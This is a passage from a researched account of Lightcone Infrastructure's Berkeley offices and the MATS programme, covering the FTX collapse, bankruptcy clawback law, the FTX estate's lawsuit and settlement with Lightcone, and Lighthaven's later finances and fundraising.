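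Habryka wrote that people who dislike seeing their community become more professional often invent fancy reasons for preferring the old ways, and he suspected that some of his own list came from that feeling. His account of the pressure to exclude people is harder to attribute to nostalgia, because he describes a decision he made and regrets.

### Pace's complaints and the scholars' replies

In January 2023, when FTX's collapse was already affecting how people saw the previous year, Ben Pace gave his reasons for wanting to stop running the offices. He thought the community had become more careerist. Many newcomers, he wrote, wanted "an interesting, well-paying job in a place with nice nerds", or had noticed how much money funders were giving out on trust. One office user told him it was often impossible to tell newcomers who were curious about research from those trying to learn how to win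 grants, because they asked such similar questions.

Pace partly blamed his own choice of members. Over the previous year he had mostly admitted people and organisations in good standing with the wider movement, and major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX counted towards that. So the grants affected who could have a desk and whom a visiting scholar might meet at lunch.

He complained that the MATS scholars had come without the office team getting to know them first. He would rather have run a four-day workshop, spent time thinking with the participants, and then invested in a few of the best. He also saw few new collaborations begin at the office except between people with a long history. He had hoped for songs and in-jokes, which he took as signs that people cared about a place.

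Before the offices closed, Pace interviewed the leaders of three resident organisations and 13 other people, for about 45 minutes each. They told him about good effects of the office that he hadn't known of, though he doesn't list them, and he came away more hopeful about building something similar. The people he interviewed were still using the office in January, so the interviews would have missed anyone who had disliked it and left.

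A scholar from Wentworth's group described the same office with much more enthusiasm. Lightcone served lunch and dinner every day, and the scholar guessed that the meals provided at least 15% of the programme's value. The scholar advised joining whatever conversation Wentworth was in. But social events ran late and the group met at ten in the morning. The scholar needed more than ten hours' sleep and was tired almost every day for the first three weeks, which wasted perhaps a fifth of the value of Wentworth's workshops. The scholar also advised newcomers to be nice to everyone, because "You never know when you might be talking to a grantmaker over dinner." Habryka had worried about a similar closeness between money and social life.

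Neither the scholar nor the diarist describes what the offices and shared houses were like for women. Pace mentions sexual assault only as one of the reasons for keeping someone out.

Jay Bailey, the Australian scholar, said that MATS was an excellent place to get work done and that he had made connections there. He was writing for the programme's own website, but he did find a collaborator on the course, which Pace thought rarely happened at the office. His *Reflections on my 5-month AI alignment upskilling grant* describes a computer science degree from a university ranked around 1,000th and three and a half years as a software engineer. When he applied for the grant, his only machine learning experience was half an online course. A four-day workshop that picked out a few of the best might well have passed him over.

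## Court claims and later accounts: what changed after FTX collapsed

Lightcone completed its purchase of the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel, on 4 November 2022. Six days later the people who ran the Future Fund resigned, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that the team had announced its resignation in an open letter. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and their colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had come to doubt the legitimacy of the business behind the fund. They thought the fund would probably fail to honour many of its existing grant commitments. They set up an email address for grantees and offered to help as private individuals, but they had no more money to give out. A researcher who had quit a job because of a promised grant could now have neither the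 job nor the grant.

In the comments under the letter, people compared what they had known about Bankman-Fried. Several early employees had left his trading firm, Alameda Research, together in 2018. One of them remembered telling at least a few people that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell, and guessed they had taken it as exaggeration. Habryka wrote that almost everyone he had asked told him to assume Bankman-Fried lied much more than most people, though nobody he spoke to expected fraud on this scale. Habryka had complained privately when people promoted stories about Bankman-Fried's Corolla, because Bankman-Fried was living in one of the most lavish properties in the Bahamas.

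Habryka had taken FTX's grants anyway. He thought it was acceptable to take money from someone of bad character if that person gave it openly and willingly, which assumes the money was theirs to give. He also thought that taking it left better funders with more to spend on other things.

### Why a charity can owe money it has already spent

When a company goes bankrupt, its estate collects what it can for the creditors. FTX's creditors included customers who couldn't withdraw their deposits. The estate can also demand the return of some payments the company made earlier, which is called a clawback. Under section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code, it can recover a payment made in the two years before the bankruptcy if the company intended to cheat its creditors, or if the company was insolvent and didn't get fair value in return, regardless of intent.

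Lawyers call both of these "fraudulent transfers", even if the recipient did nothing wrong. A shop that sold FTX $10,000 of office chairs in good faith can keep the money, because FTX got the chairs. A charity that accepted a $10,000 grant in good faith usually can't use that defence, because it gave FTX nothing in exchange.

A charity that has already spent its grant may still have to repay it from other funds, because the estate is claiming a sum of money. Being unable to pay matters mainly in the negotiations, because an estate has little reason to spend years winning a judgment it can't collect.

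A 1998 law protects some charitable donations in bankruptcy. It covers gifts from individuals but not from companies or foundations, and it doesn't protect them under section 548 if the donor intended to defraud creditors. Habryka thinks this part of the law is broken, and says several judges have ruled against nonprofits in cases they found unfair and called for changes.

A commenter who knew the law well disagreed with him about how much a reform should do for Lightcone. FTX had made all its payments to Lightcone within about seven months. If the law protected gifts that recent, an owner who expected the company to fail could give the creditors' money to a favourite cause. The commenter also pointed out that the charity had at least got some work done with the money, while FTX's victims had got nothing from it. The commenter thought strong protection for large gifts might be reasonable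 if the donor company had passed a proper audit. Few grantees could have audited FTX themselves, but such a rule would give them a reason to ask whether a donor had been audited.

The estate's lawyers worked down a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations, starting with the largest, according to a 2024 report by a court-appointed examiner. They had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing any of them, and concluded that pursuing the smallest grants would cost more than it brought in. But Molly, writing for Open Philanthropy's legal team in *FTX Examiner Report*, knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters. Most of the Future Fund's grants for a summer of research were below $50,000. The letters must have alarmed anyone who had spent the money on rent in Berkeley, even if the estate never followed up.

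The FTX estate was still in court over donations in January 2026, when it lost a case about $650,000 in bonus pay that a former FTX employee had directed to a nonprofit. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026) reported that the estate would appeal.

### Recipients who gave the money back

The Alignment Research Center said it would return its $1.25 million because the money "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors." Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse* includes that wording but marks the claim as unsupported by the source it cites, so the details are less certain than those of the court settlements.

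Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism and several related projects, announced in *EV updates* in December 2023 that its British and American branches had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. If the examiner's $70 million includes this payment, Effective Ventures accounts for more than a third of it.

The American branch paid about $22.5 million of the total. In return, the estate gave up its claim to roughly $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. A commenter on *Habryka's Quick takes* thought the branch had probably concluded that it had no workable defence for the 2022 money. The older payments were harder to recover, partly because some were made more than four years before the bankruptcy and the estate would have had to show that Alameda was already insolvent in 2018.

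According to the same commenter, the court papers show about $750,000 of the American branch's FTX money as earmarked for the Long-Term Future Fund. That fund had supported the summer's MATS cohort, so a little FTX money may have reached MATS indirectly. Even if the fund's whole contribution came from FTX, it would be less than a quarter of the cohort's known grants.

Effective Ventures said the settlement money was either left over from FTX or came from donors who knew what it was for. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying, though he says it refused when he asked in 2023 for money that Lightcone could return to FTX's creditors. He also asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing debts.

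### The case against Lightcone

The estate sued on 13 May 2024, and the Delaware Bankruptcy Court docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists four defendants. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, was the nonprofit through which Lightcone legally operated. Lightcone Rose Garden LLC had bought the hotel, and the FTX Foundation had made grants. The fourth defendant, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., was a company Habryka had set up for future projects. He says it had never done anything more substantial than receive $50 in its bank account.

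The estate wanted almost $5 million back. Its complaint included two payments of $500,000 that an FTX-linked company, North Dimension, had sent to a title company in July and August 2022 as a deposit on the hotel. The estate described these as a loan that Lightcone had never repaid. It also alleged that CFAR had used a material part of a $1.5 million grant from October to support Lightcone and to buy and renovate the hotel. It made this allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they suspect but haven't yet been able to check.

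Habryka answered that Lightcone had already spent nearly all of its roughly $4 million in grants when FTX failed. The other $1 million was in escrow, meaning a third party held it until the sale went through, and had never belonged to Lightcone. It was due to go back to FTX at about the time FTX collapsed. The escrow company tried to contact North Dimension at its usual address but got no reply. As far as Habryka knew, the money was still in escrow in 2024, and he couldn't understand why the estate hadn't collected it.

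Before the lawsuit, Lightcone offered to settle with the FTX estate for about $700,000 of Lightcone's roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. Habryka says this was more than Lightcone had left unspent and uncommitted when FTX collapsed. The estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer.

Commenters on the EA Forum pressed Habryka on why Lightcone hadn't simply paid. He had often written about the harm effective altruism had done through its ties to FTX, and Effective Ventures had returned everything it received from FTX in 2022. One commenter calculated that the offer came to about 17.5 cents on the dollar, and thought Lightcone's lack of money was a weak argument for a low settlement if the deal would also release CFAR and the hotel company. Habryka wouldn't say whether those two had made offers, because answering might have ended the confidentiality of his legal advice.

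He said he would probably have returned the money if he could have. Lightcone had run out of cash by early 2023, after paying for work on the hotel, and stayed in the red until about the third quarter of that year.

Habryka was more apologetic about the letters. The estate complained that Lightcone had ignored its attempts to make contact in 2023, and he admitted ignoring some of them. He had spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, and he thought all of them had told him to wait. By 2024 he believed this advice had been a mistake. He also thought "my lawyer told me so" was generally a bad excuse for behaving immorally, though he didn't feel very guilty about his own decision.

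In July 2024 the defence asked the court to dismiss the suit, calling it "fatally flawed" (Lever 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*). The two sides then settled. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka's fundraising post from late 2024, says Lightcone paid $1.7 million. He calls this around half of the $4 million it had received, though it is closer to 43%. Legal fees came to another 15%, or about $600,000, and the dispute took most of his energy for a year.

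Lightcone spent about $2.3 million on the claim, less than the $4 million it had received. The estate got $1 million more than Lightcone had first offered. We can't infer from either result how a judge would have ruled.

Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million, partly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn expects to pay only half of each grant the fund recommends to Lightcone until he has withheld a total of $1.29 million. Lightcone is in effect repaying most of the settlement out of grants it would otherwise have received.

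### Who paid for the hotel

The hotel cost $16.5 million. According to the estate, Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company that belongs to Tallinn, lent Lightcone $20 million to buy and renovate it. A LessWrong user who asked *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd* had found the company in county property records and on a list of FTX's creditors. Tallinn helped pay a settlement to the estate, which apparently owed his company money.

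The loan exceeded the purchase price by $3.5 million, so FTX grants are unlikely to have paid for the building. FTX did provide the deposit, and Habryka says it encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. But he had recommended borrowing from someone else, partly because he worried that a long-term loan from FTX would entangle the two organizations further.

It is harder to rule out that FTX money helped pay for the renovation. Habryka has put the total cost at $7 million to $8 million, including $1.2 million for the property next door. About $3.5 million came from Tallinn's loan, and he attributes most of the remaining $3 million or so to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy. But FTX's last grant to Lightcone, for general support, arrived in October 2022, just before work began on the hotel. Even if no FTX money went to contractors, FTX may have helped with the renovation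 by covering other expenses, such as offices, which freed Lightcone's other money for building work.

### The end of the offices

Lightcone had meant to move its shared offices into the hotel. Instead, on 26 January 2023, Habryka and Pace told users that the offices would close on 24 March, a date they thought would not disrupt the current MATS mentorships. They offered anyone who wanted to stay an introduction to WeWork, which charged between $1,000 and $6,000 a month for a room.

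Habryka said the offices were worth running only if the community they served was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had doubted this well before November, and the collapse greatly strengthened his doubt. He thought FTX's loose attitude to honesty, and its readiness to justify aggressive plans by their expected results, were common in effective altruism. He also said he was only slightly better at judging the character of Anthropic's leaders than he had been with FTX's. Since he thought there was a fair chance that helping the community grow was doing harm, he wanted to stop and think before spending more on it.

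Pace also had practical objections. He thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of each week in a space to understand what was going wrong there, and running two sites would mean a lot of travel. An office was also hard to experiment with, because people had come to rely on their desks.

Lightcone was running out of money that winter, which may have contributed to the closure of its offices. But Habryka's list of worries from October 2022 suggests the offices might have closed, or at least changed a great deal, even if FTX had survived.

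Lightcone shrank from about $8 million a year to $3 million, and FTX was only one reason. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna make most of their grants, stopped accepting Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund Lightcone. Habryka attributes this to concern for Moskovitz's reputation and says the foundation would no longer fund almost any work to build the rationality community. He estimated very roughly that two-thirds of Lightcone's 2022 funding had been lost with FTX and Open Philanthropy, and that repayments to Tallinn would absorb another sixth, leaving one-sixth. In 2023 the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each, which helped Lightcone survive the year.

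### Lighthaven

The hotel became Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet for conferences, research programmes and a few resident scholars. Habryka filled it with nooks for up to about eight people, so that large groups would split into smaller conversations. By late 2024 the residents included Wentworth and Lorell.

Habryka had expected the campus to lose about $1 million a year. It did somewhat better, because more people wanted to rent it than he had planned for:

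| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.8M | $3.2M |
| Costs, including $1M mortgage interest | $2.6M | $3.6M |
| Shortfall | $0.8M | $0.4M |

He has said that Lighthaven would make sense in hindsight even without FTX, but that nobody would have risked funding it beforehand. He calculates a net cost of $2.5 million by adding about $3 million of donations for the renovation to $1.5 million of operating losses up to that point, then subtracting the $2 million that the old offices would have cost over the same period.

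That figure assumes the property is worth the $20 million Lightcone owes on it. Habryka thinks most buyers would turn it back into an ordinary hotel and might pay only $15 million, in which case the net cost would be $7.5 million. His higher valuation is plausible if another owner could rent it out for weddings and company events as successfully as Lightcone rents it for conferences. His claim about risk is harder to check, but he was in the negotiations, and the money available in 2022 probably did make a $20 million loan for a conference venue seem less reckless.

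By December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure needed about $2 million to get through 2026. Habryka wrote that if it raised less than $1.4 million and had no firm promises of more, he expected to shut it down and start selling Lighthaven. By June 2026, Lightcone's donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155, which may not have included gifts made in other ways. A LessWrong post from the same month, which CinnasVerses quotes on another forum, describes Lighthaven as still operating and paying 5% interest on its mortgage.

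LessWrong had its busiest year in 2025, with almost twice as many visitors as in 2024. Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's widely read scenario about the arrival of very powerful AI.

### MATS and the money after 2022

MATS grew while Lightcone was cutting its budget. By the summer of 2023, MATS had 60 scholars, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, and it still runs in Berkeley and London. FTX had never been its main funder, and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation found it easier to support training new researchers than a website and a campus for the rationality community.

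The Survival and Flourishing Fund's large increase in AI safety grants in 2023 suggests that Tallinn became more important to the whole field. He was now a donor to Lightcone and owned the company that held its mortgage, and Lightcone was repaying him for most of its FTX settlement.

In late 2025, Lightcone's supporters were hoping for a new group of donors. Habryka had raised the possibility of large gifts from Anthropic employees. One reader asked whether a few of them might cover most of Lightcone's budget once Anthropic went public, and thought it would be sad if Lightcone closed just before their money arrived.
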